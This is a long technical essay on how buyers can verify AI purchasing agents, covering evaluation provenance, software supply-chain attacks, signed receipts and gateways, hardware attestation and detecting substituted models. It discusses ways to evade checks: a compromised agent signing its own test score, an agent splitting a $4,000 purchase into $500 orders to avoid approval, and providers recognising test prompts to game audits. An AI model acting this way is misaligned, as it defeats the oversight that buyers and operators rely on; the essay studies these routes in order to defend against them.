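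When the supplier raises the limit to $50,000, the hashes of the approval policy and the manifest both change, so the statement no longer applies to the agent. A buyer who receives the new manifest can see that only the approval policy differs, which a single hash of all the settings wouldn't show. The buyer may reasonably decide that the score of 3 in 200 still holds, because the limit doesn't affect how often the agent obeys a planted instruction. If the system prompt or a tool description had changed, the buyer would need a new test.

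SLSA's levels cover builds and source code, but they translate fairly well to evaluations:

| Build level | Rough equivalent for an evaluation |
|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier runs the test and writes down the score |
| 2 | An outside platform runs the test and signs the score, but the supplier can influence the machine it runs on |
| 3 | An outside platform runs the test, and neither the supplier nor the agent can reach the scoring program or the signing key |

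Buyers could compare such statements automatically only if laboratories agreed on a predicate type. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz proposed an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, AUDIT, to standardise audit data for AI agents. Its draft charter covers delegation and how an agent's authorisation changes over time, but not evaluations. The group's work might therefore yield a common format for approval policies. Brooks (2026) asked in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* how the parties would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the group would have to rely on identifiers developed elsewhere.

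### When the model is behind a provider's interface

Many suppliers never hold the model's files. They send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and receive text back, so neither the supplier nor the laboratory can compute the first hash in the manifest.

Some version control systems identify a revision by a number instead of a hash, and SLSA accepts this if the identifier includes the repository and the system documents how it keeps revisions from changing. A similar record can partly substitute for a model's hash. It consists of the provider's name, the exact version identifier and the provider's published commitment not to change that version. The identifier must not be an alias such as "latest", which the provider can point to a new model at any time.

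| Component | What the laboratory can record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version identifier and the provider's commitment not to change it |
| Request settings | Hash of the settings sent with each request, such as the degree of randomness |
| System prompt, tool definitions, approval policy | Hash of the full text, as before |
| Test conversations | Hash of every request and response, with times |

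A version identifier is much weaker evidence than a hash, because the buyer has to take the provider's word that the model behind it has not changed. The provider might also add its own instructions or filters, or run a compressed copy of the model, without changing the identifier. The provider could strengthen the evidence by signing a statement that links the identifier to a hash of the model's files and of any hidden instructions. The statement would hold the provider to a specific claim without revealing the files or the instructions.

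The hash of the test conversations helps in a later dispute because it can reveal changes to the record of what the model answered in February. It can't show which model would answer today. To check whether the model is still the same, the laboratory could repeat part of the test, although a different score might also come from chance.

### Rewritten tags: tj-actions

An attack in March 2025 showed the value of identifying software by hash rather than by name. Attackers gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that more than 23,000 projects used in automated builds on GitHub. Most of these projects referred to it by a version tag, a label that points to a particular revision. The attackers moved the existing tags to a malicious revision, which printed the projects' passwords and keys in their build logs. Anyone could read those logs on public projects.

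The altered program would have passed a check of its name and version. Projects that had specified a revision by its hash before the attack kept running the old code. SLSA's source rules would have blocked the change, because they forbid moving a tag once it exists. A log like Go's would have exposed the change to every user whose software checked the log.

According to Adventures in Nodeland, OpenAI blamed a later exposure to a malicious package on using a floating tag instead of a fixed hash, and on having no minimum age for new packages. Approving an agent's tool by name creates the same weakness as a floating tag, because the code behind the name can change after approval.

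### A trusted maintainer: XZ Utils

A fixed hash would not have protected the first users of a malicious release of XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given its creator control of many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time.

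The signatures were valid because the attacker was a maintainer. But the instructions that activated the backdoor were in the release archive and not in the public source code. Anyone who had rebuilt the archive from the public code and compared the two would have found the difference. A signed build record from a hosted platform would have forced the attacker to put those instructions in the public code. The attacker had permission to do that, but someone might have spotted them there.

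Review by a second trusted person might have stopped the attack, but only if that person had understood it. The attacker had hidden the rest of the backdoor in what looked like damaged test files.

The supplier is in Jia Tan's position because it is the legitimate source of its own approval policy. If it signed a false $500 limit, the buyer could use the valid signature to identify who was responsible, but not to find out the real limit.

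### Valid provenance on malicious packages: TanStack

In May 2026, attackers obtained valid provenance without being maintainers. TanStack publishes popular JavaScript packages, which it builds on GitHub. The attack had three steps, according to SLSA (2026):

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured process ran code from the proposal with the project's own permissions, before anyone had accepted it.
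2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's later builds shared.
3. The next release builds loaded those files. The malicious code read the build's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages and sign their provenance.

On 11 May the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The packages stole passwords and keys from developers' machines and used them to infect more than 170 packages in all. Unit 42, a security research group, described the initial packages as the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. The provenance gave the correct build platform, repository and release process. Rapid7 noted that the attackers hadn't modified the release process.

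So a buyer who checked the signature, the log entry and the expected builder would have accepted the packages. A review of TanStack's source code would probably have missed the malicious files, because they were in the cache. SLSA's maintainers wrote that a signed artifact is not necessarily trustworthy.

Some reports had credited the packages with SLSA Level 3 provenance. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache attack. Their argument is sound, although they have an interest in defending their standard. Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in another's cache and keeps signing credentials out of a build's reach. The attack depended on planting files in a shared cache and reaching those credentials. The maintainers concede that the misconfiguration that began the attack falls outside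 their standard, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still get a valid record.

Two other checks could have exposed the packages. An independent rebuild wouldn't have used the poisoned cache, so where builds are reproducible, its output would have differed from the published packages. An alert for packages published by failed builds would have caught the attack within minutes, because the malware broke TanStack's tests and both builds that published malicious packages failed, but standard provenance tools don't check whether a build succeeded. Outsiders noticed the attack after about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack admitted detection might have taken far longer if the tests had not broken.

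AlgeriaTech News describes a second case, in which attackers published malicious packages under Red Hat's name, also with valid provenance. The process they used ran after a change to any branch, including unreviewed ones. If the attackers worked from an unreviewed branch, a rule accepting releases only from the main branch might have caught them.

| Incident | What would have passed | What would have caught it |
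|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, 2025 | Program name and version tag | A hash fixed before the attack, or a ban on moving tags |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | The maintainer's signature | A rebuild from the public source code |
| TanStack, 2026 | Signature, log entry, builder, repository and release process | Isolated builds, an independent rebuild or an alert on failed builds |
| Red Hat, 2026 | Signature, package name and release process | Possibly a rule limiting releases to the main branch |

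Provenance still makes some attacks harder. An outsider who registers a package with a deceptive name can't produce a build record from the genuine repository. A missing build record can also be a warning. When attackers published malicious versions of the package axios by hand, those versions lacked one.

### What the incidents mean for evaluations

A testing laboratory could repeat TanStack's mistake. The agent under test may be able to run code, and the material it reads is malicious by design. If the laboratory keeps its signing credentials on the machine where the agent runs, a compromised agent could sign its own score. The laboratory should score and sign on a separate machine and start each test from a clean copy of the test environment.

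Other laboratories can serve the same purpose as independent rebuilders by running the same test on the same manifest. Their results may differ because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.5 per cent, a second run of 200 attempts would produce seven or fewer successful attacks about 99 per cent of the time. Five successful attacks would therefore be consistent with the supplier's three, while 30 would show that one of the tests was faulty or that the two laboratories had tested different agents.

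## The case for records written by a second party

Two laboratories can contradict each other about the purchasing agent because each writes its own record of its test. But only the supplier records the agent's orders and approvals, so a buyer can check whether that record has changed but has no other record to compare it with. Some designers therefore want a second party, outside the operator's control, to record the same events as they happen. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces the idea to Mesopotamian clay contracts of about 3000 BCE, into which named witnesses pressed their own seals.

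For an AI agent, the second party writing the records could be the server that grants it permission, a gateway its actions pass through, or the recipient of an action.

### Permissions as grants

Many websites let a user give an app limited access to an account without handing over a password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, in which an authorisation server grants or refuses access. If it grants access, it issues a token that the app presents to the website. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard to agents. This Internet-Draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards and adds no new protocol. The draft's six authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group on software identities has since adopted the draft.

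When an agent acts for a user, the process has five steps:

1. The agent sends the user to the authorisation server with a request for particular access.
2. The user logs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server gives the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
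5. The agent presents the token to the service it wants to use. The service checks which agent is calling, for whom and with what permissions, and allows or refuses the action.

AIMS requires a tamper-evident log of these decisions. Each entry must identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. The log must also cover any later withdrawal of access.

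Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window, with a question such as "Place this order?" and a button. Under AIMS, the agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". It should turn the click into a request to the authorisation server, which can send a notification to the person's phone and wait for the answer. The operator's software draws the confirmation window and could log a click that never happened, but it cannot issue a grant from someone else's server. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for phone notifications fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

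The operator can still hide what it does under a grant it already holds. If a token lets the agent order parts for an hour, the server may record only one entry whether the agent places one order or fifty. A separate grant for each order would leave a fuller record, but the agent would have to stop and request each one.

AIMS leaves open who runs the server. If the supplier runs it, the grants are just another record by the supplier. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee, describes an arrangement that would suit a buyer better. The platform that hosts an agent signs a statement of the agent's identity, and an authorisation server decides what the agent may do. That server is commonly run by the company whose service the agent is trying to use. Carleton also points out that companies often give all their agents one shared credential,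 in which case a service can't record which agent acted.

A service that already uses OAuth can adopt Carleton's design by changing only the part of the server that issues tokens. Human approval is probably a greater burden, because the agent has to wait for it. According to the Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), companies with no previous agreement face a further difficulty because the receiving company has to judge permissions that the other company's system issued.

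Tokens can contain users' identities and details of transactions, and the authorisation server receives data showing which services an agent uses and for whom. Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens that expire quickly and carry little personal data. Services should log a token's hash or identifier instead of the token itself.

### Gateways that log every action

A gateway is a separate program that stands between an agent and outside services. It sees individual actions, which an authorisation server may not. A typical gateway would work like this:

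1. The operator blocks the agent's other routes to outside services and gives the credentials for those services only to the gateway.
2. The agent sends the gateway each action it wants to take.
3. The gateway applies its rules, and allows the action, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. It signs a log entry and forwards any action it has allowed.
5. It logs the service's reply.

The last step records what happens after a decision, which the log in Microsoft's toolkit does not cover. A compromised agent also can't edit the entries, because it has no access to the gateway's log or signing key.

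However, the operator runs the gateway in most existing designs, several of which Figuera surveyed. AgentROA's gateway sends signed records to a transparency log, but the gateway is part of the operator's network. Attested Intelligence keeps the signing keys away from the agent but not from the operator. Pipelock runs alongside the agent, and its developers plan a version in which an independent third party signs, but they had not released it by the time of the survey. These gateways protect a supplier against its own agent, but unless an outside company runs them, they are little better for a buyer who doubts the supplier than the sealed logs that operators keep.

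Even an outside gateway records only what passes through it. The supplier could send a $40,000 order from a different server with a different credential. The receiving company can prevent this by accepting only orders that come through the gateway. False approvals are harder to prevent, because the gateway may have to rely on the supplier's software to report that a person approved an order.

Every action has to wait for the gateway's check. If the gateway fails, the operator must either stop the agent or let it continue without a record. The privacy risk is also high, since a gateway has to read the orders to enforce a spending limit. A company that ran one for the supplier would hold price and purchase data for all the supplier's customers, along with the credentials for placing orders.

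### Receipts from the party that receives an action

The service that receives an agent's request can record what the agent asked for without an intermediary. Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello in which the service signs a receipt and encrypts it for the agent's owner. The owner is the person or company the agent acts for, and may be different from the operator.

1. The agent presents an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so nobody can substitute another key.
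2. The service checks the token and performs or refuses the action.
3. It writes a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs it with its own.
5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log that has outside witnesses.

To find the receipts later, the owner hashes the token and searches the log for every entry with that hash. The owner then checks each inclusion proof and signature, and decrypts the contents. The operator can't forge a receipt without a service's signing key. But if the supplier issued the tokens, it could put its own encryption key in them, and the buyer couldn't read the receipts.

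Receipts require little computation or storage. On a laptop, Figuera's software created a receipt in about 0.45 milliseconds and verified one in about 0.28. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the order. An owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Sending a receipt to the log takes longer, but the service can do that after it has answered the agent.

An operator can avoid leaving receipts by using services that don't issue them. It can also collude with a service to produce a false receipt, although the other services in the same transaction would have no matching receipts. The owner also may not receive every receipt. If a log held twenty and returned ten, all ten would still verify. Figuera's suggested remedies include submitting receipts to several logs and downloading a log in full.

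Encryption hides the contents of a receipt but not which service signed it or the hash of the agent's token, so anyone can count the receipts a service has issued under one token. Anyone who has held the token, including the operator, can also tell which agent those receipts concern. Owners have to keep their private keys, because losing one makes all past receipts unreadable.

The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to do this work for someone else's benefit. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. It might rise if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more to services that issued them.

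### The AUDIT proposal

An auditor who had grants, gateway logs and receipts for the same order would still have to work out which entries belonged together. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the Fraunhofer Institute SIT want their proposed AUDIT working group to standardise the links. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Without connected records, the user can't tell which of the three was at fault.

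In their architecture, users' systems, agents and services each write their own records and attach a shared identifier. Services record a request as they received it, whatever the agent reports. An independent auditing service signs the records and submits them to a transparency log. The architecture has four types of record:

| Record | What it covers | Example from the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
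| Interaction | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals | A person at the supplier approves an order |
| Action | A request to an outside system | The agent places the order |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another | The agent asks a second agent to compare prices |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The approval limit rises from $500 to $50,000 |

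An authorisation transition record contains the old permissions, the new ones, the cause of the change and the person or system responsible. The supplier never made this entry on 3 March, and the architecture would not have forced it to, because no outsider saw the setting change. An outside authorisation server could have recorded the change if the limit had been part of a grant.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow a cheaper arrangement in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators, though the buyer would have copies that the supplier couldn't alter. They say the architecture does not protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or an operator that colludes with everyone else involved.

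The proposal has moved slowly. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request to the IETF for a "Birds of a Feather" session, an initial discussion that can lead to a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July and gave no reason in the request's public history.

AUDIT got a session at IETF 127, the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The 90-minute agenda included talks on uses by individuals and companies, half an hour of open discussion about the group's scope and charter, and closing questions to the room. It excluded presentations of technical solutions. The IETF does not appear to have published the answers to those questions by early December, when the architecture was still an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

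The shared identifier helps auditors but creates a privacy problem. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the San Francisco meeting, worries that services could use such identifiers to connect a person's activities. Records of an agent's instructions can reveal much more than browsing history. For example, they might show that someone has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service and logging hashes of conversations instead of their text. The log would still reveal when each interaction took place.

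### Receipts for the purchasing agent

The buyer can write receipts without waiting for a standard or for other companies to adopt Sello. If it accepts the purchasing agent on 10 March and the agent sends its orders to the buyer's own ordering system, the buyer both receives the agent's actions and wants a record of them, so it has a strong reason to write receipts.

At 2:14 a.m. on 17 March, the ordering system alerts the agent that a part is running low. Two seconds later, the agent orders $4,200 worth of parts, though the registry still shows an approval limit of $500. The buyer's system signs a receipt and logs it. Sello's standard fields contain only a hash of the order, so the buyer adds the amount in an optional field.

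The receipt can't show what limit the supplier has set, but it does show an order that a person should have approved under the declared limit. Nobody could have reviewed it in two seconds. Either the limit has changed or the approval step has failed, and the buyer can stop accepting orders while it finds out which.

Most cases would be less obvious. If the order had arrived an hour later, a person might have approved it. The buyer should therefore require a signed approval with every order above $500 and include the approval's hash in the receipt. The supplier then couldn't invent an approval in April for an order that had arrived without one.

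The supplier might also claim that the buyer made up the order, which the log alone can't disprove. AIMS includes a standard way for agents to sign individual web requests, and the buyer could reject unsigned orders. In a dispute, the buyer could then produce an order signed with the agent's key and the supplier's signed declaration that a person approves every order of that size.

An authorisation server or an outside gateway would give the buyer different evidence:

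| What the supplier does | Buyer's own authorisation server, with a grant for each order | Gateway run by an outside company | Buyer's receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises its limit but places no order above $500 | No sign of the change | No sign of the change | No sign of the change |
| Orders $4,200 of parts without approval | Refuses the order or asks the buyer's employee | Logs the order and can hold it | Show a large order with no approval |
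| Lets software approve the order and reports that a person did | Still refuses or asks the buyer's employee | Logs a false approval | Show an order that appears to be approved |
| Sends the order by a route that avoids the gateway | Still refuses or asks the buyer's employee | No record | Show the order |

None of this would have helped the buyer on 10 March, when it was deciding whether to accept the agent and had not yet received any orders. Other customers might have received large unapproved orders since 3 March, but the buyer would know only if they told it. If the agent only ever bought $300 parts for this buyer, the receipts might never reveal the new limit.

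If the buyer had its own authorisation server, it could set a $500 limit that the supplier could not change. The supplier's $50,000 setting would then not affect this buyer's orders. But the buyer's staff would have to review every order above $500, which the supplier had promised to do.

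## The case for hardware proof of what is running

The buyer would not have to repeat the supplier's reviews if it could check which rules the supplier's server was applying. Supporters of hardware attestation argue that a registry entry is of little use without such a check, because the buyer cannot tie the entry to the agent that is answering. The purchasing agent passed every registry check on 10 March because of this gap. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for governing machine identities, describes the same gap for models, where an agent can present correctly issued credentials while running a compromised model.

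### From protected memory to a signed report

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor seals off, so that even the operating system and the machine's administrator should not be able to read or change the program inside. It may hold one program, often called an enclave, or an entire virtual machine. Cloud companies rent out such machines as "confidential computing".

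The hardware can also report what it has loaded. Suppose the supplier runs its agent this way and publishes the software's hash in the registry. The buyer's check would then go as follows:

1. When the agent starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The result is called the measurement.
2. The buyer connects and sends a fresh random number.
3. The hardware produces a report containing the measurement, the random number and the public key that the agent will use for this connection.
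4. It signs the report with a key that the supplier should be unable to extract. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
5. The buyer verifies the signature, the random number and the connection key, then compares the measurement with the published hash.

The random number stops the supplier from replaying an old report. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that including the connection key is meant to make the report apply only to this connection.

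Whether the buyer would have caught the 3 March change depends on where the supplier kept the limit. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes one arrangement for packaged programs in which the report includes the hash of a policy file as well as the measurement, and measured software inside the protected machine rejects any policy file that doesn't match the hash. A supplier could treat its approval rules the same way.

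| Where the supplier keeps the $500 limit | What the buyer sees after it becomes $50,000 |
|---|---|
| In the measured program | A different measurement |
| In a policy file whose hash is in the report | The same measurement and a different policy hash |
| In a database that the program reads as it runs | No difference |
| In an approval service on another server | No difference |

### "Attestable Audits"

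Attestation can also connect an evaluation score to the model that is answering. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a three-step procedure for this:

1. **Prepare.** The developer may compress the model inside an enclave so that it needs less memory. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the enclave an encrypted model, and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and test data. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. Its attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, program and data, and goes into a transparency log.
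3. **Use.** Another enclave fetches the attestations from the log, loads the model and stops if the hash is wrong. Each reply to a user comes with an attestation linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the reply.

The design has six security goals. The attestation must identify the model by hash, and it must tie results to an approved version of the audit. The weights and test data must stay confidential. Keeping the test data secret also makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the questions. The enclave software and the hashes must be public. No trace of one user's session may remain when the next one begins, and users must be able to authenticate each reply.

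Schnabl and colleagues assume that some attackers can intercept and alter network traffic, and that others have privileged or physical access to the machine and can copy its memory or roll it back to an earlier state. They exclude attacks that only make the service unavailable, and they trust the hardware vendor.

Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit the available memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation task, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke harmful replies.

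| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The enclave was only about 10 per cent slower than the ordinary processor but cost twice as much, mainly because Amazon requires a larger machine for it. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor (GPU) is for the ordinary processor. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

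This may matter less than it sounds for an occasional evaluation. If each of the 200 attempts to plant an instruction in the purchasing agent took 2,000 tokens, the test would cost about $23. But because the agent would answer at under two tokens a second, the test would take 60 hours, which is longer than a buyer would wait.

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but other limits would remain. Users have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each user choose which vendor to trust, but a breach of any one system could then leak the model and the test. Developers would still have to compress the largest models, which do not fit on one GPU.

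Compression also weakens the result, because the procedure lets a developer audit the compressed model, deploy the original and present the score as an approximation. The two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although part of that gap may be because the compressed version had less room for text. The prototype also tested a model alone, whereas the purchasing agent has tools, a system prompt and approval rules.

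### Faster audits and live agents

The speed problem has since shrunk. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and evaluated three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Hashing and signing took between 0.1 and 11 per cent of the running time. An MMLU evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with the fastest attestation method and 7.73 minutes without attestation. The comparison machine already had hardware protection switched on, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the protection itself.

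Hashing the model's weights slowed the start of live use. A single prompt to Llama took 43 seconds instead of 15, but a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights only once, at start-up.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design closest to the purchasing agent. It is meant to let an agent's developer prove, without revealing the agent, that a particular safety filter ran. The enclave measures an open-source program that contains the filter and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The private agent loads afterwards, and each reply can carry a signed report.

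They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. In simulated attacks, they changed the filter's code 10 times, the report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. Replies and filtering took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server, and each report added a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the smallest ordinary server that would be adequate.

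A supplier could put its approval rule in the measured program, which would hold any order above $500 until a person approved it. The buyer would then have evidence that the rule had run on a particular order, and the supplier could keep its system prompt secret. But that evidence would not show that the rule had worked, because the supplier's agent could split a $4,000 purchase into eight orders of $500, none of which would need approval.

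### How Apple joins attestation to a public log

Apple has used attestation with a transparency log since 2024 on its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company logs the measurements of all code that runs on these servers. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log, so Apple can't quietly move requests to unlogged software.

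Apple also promised to publish each release for outside inspection within 90 days of logging it or once an update was available, whichever came first. A phone may therefore trust a release for some weeks before any outsider has examined it.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's own security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only record of the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rest on at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers Ernst & Young's audit of the company's controls over setting up these servers from May 2025 to April 2026.

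Google relied more heavily on an auditor for the first release of its similar service, Private AI Compute, and postponed further attestation. The auditor vouched for the design, but users' devices could not make the comparison that an iPhone makes in that release.

Apple could impose the check because it writes the phone's software, as Google could through Chrome. Buyers of the purchasing agent don't share any such software. They would also want a different guarantee, because Apple's guarantees cover the privacy of users' data, not how well a model behaves.

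### What a measurement leaves out

An agent's behavior depends on many things the hardware doesn't measure. A remote tool's descriptions can change, as productivity-suite's did after the third call. The agent's memory grows with use, and the model may run on a provider's server.

Measured code can at least control which outside services the agent reaches. In the design by Jin and colleagues, anyone can read which services the program calls, and the program can check that it has reached the genuine provider. The buyer decides whether to trust that provider. The report can also include some inputs. *Trusted Model Environment* ties each output to hashes of the weights, inputs and system prompt that produced it, and the same could be done for an agent's stored memory.

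*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead presents AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on supercomputers and attests whether their observed actions stayed within limits derived from the job they were authorised to do. For the supplier, this would mean an attested statement that every order above $500 had an approval, whatever tool or memory had led the agent to place it. Like a gateway, the monitor could still record a false approval.

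Another objection is that a measurement identifies a policy file but doesn't show that the policy is good. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the hardware will run a bad rule as faithfully as a good one. This is a small problem when an approval rule is published, because the buyer can read it, but a large one when the code is secret. Imamura notes that the buyer can then confirm only that something with a given hash is running, and has to trust the developer about what it is.

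Imamura's remedy is to run the inspection inside protected hardware too. One attested program builds the secret source code and links the code's hash to the finished software. Another examines the same code and signs the findings, and the buyer checks that the hashes match. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model could do this inspection. The same method could attest a model's score on a test of resistance to planted instructions. So far Imamura has built only a small demonstration, which runs a security scanner on Python code and signs the result. A developer could run many inspections and show only the favourable ones, so the buyer should specify which inspections it requires.

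Even a sound inspection is limited by the quality of its tool. Llama Guard 3, one filter that Jin and colleagues used, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test. A malicious developer can also keep testing content against an open-source filter until something gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety.

### Attacks on protected hardware

In 2025 researchers published several physical attacks on these processors. According to Imamura, one of them, TEE.fail, can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a false report about what software the machine is running. SecurityWeek reported that the attack works on the latest protected machines from Intel and AMD and also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

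Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that the company's product is not meant to resist such attacks, and AMD took the same position. The guide *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) makes clear that users of AMD's system have to trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. If the supplier owns the server, the buyer has to trust the party it doubts.

Most replies therefore concern the machine's location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres resist attack much better, and Imamura recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat. The buyer then needs evidence of that location. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* proposes combining the chip maker's signature with one from the data-centre operator, and Intel has announced its own endorsement for this purpose. Apple photographs server components at high resolution during manufacture, and routes requests so that an attacker who has compromised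 one server cannot direct a chosen person's data to it.

Newer attacks have narrowed this defence. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that another cheap physical device can be used to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. In the same month, *Mior* (2026) described an attack on AMD's system that needs no physical access. Whoever controls the software that manages a server's virtual machines, normally the cloud company in a data centre, can use this attack to forge reports. A neutral host still protects the buyer against the supplier, but the buyer now relies on the host's honesty as well as its physical security. Many buyers could reasonably accept this, because a large cloud company has little to gain from faking one supplier's approval limit.

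The connection between client and server is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The research found that a client could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected deployed systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

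Hardware flaws also affect old evaluations. When a manufacturer withdraws trust from a vulnerable version of its system, attestations signed under that version no longer pass verification, and Imamura's design requires the evaluation to be run again. An operator that wants its February score to still count in two years would have to keep the tested model and the test.

### Detecting a substituted model from its replies

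When a supplier uses a model through a provider's interface, the supplier and the buyer may both be unable to get a hardware report from the provider's servers. Researchers have looked for ways to tell from the replies alone whether the provider is running the advertised model.

To save money, a provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model. It might also recognise test prompts and answer those with the advertised model, which is why Zhu, Ye and colleagues wanted tests to look like ordinary traffic (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods and found that tests on text alone work against some kinds of evasion but not others. The probabilities a model assigns to its words give stronger evidence, but not every provider reveals them.

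Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, need only the text. Their tester runs its own copy of the advertised model and asks how surprising that model would find each reply:

```
z = sum of (s - H) / square root of the sum of v
```

For each token, s is its surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it), H is the average surprise under the model's probabilities at that point, and v is the variance. A reply from the advertised model should usually score near zero. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for the setting that controls randomness. It then counts the replies that score above 3. In trials with 200 requests, it raised an alarm when this count exceeded a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and reply length.

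The trials used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The table shows the share of trials in which the test detected a provider that had swapped some of its 200 replies.

| Advertised model and replies | Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, long | Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
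| Qwen, long | Previous Qwen release, developer's own service | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Among 26 services that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. They also adapted two earlier tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The adapted tests detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions in short replies. An audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

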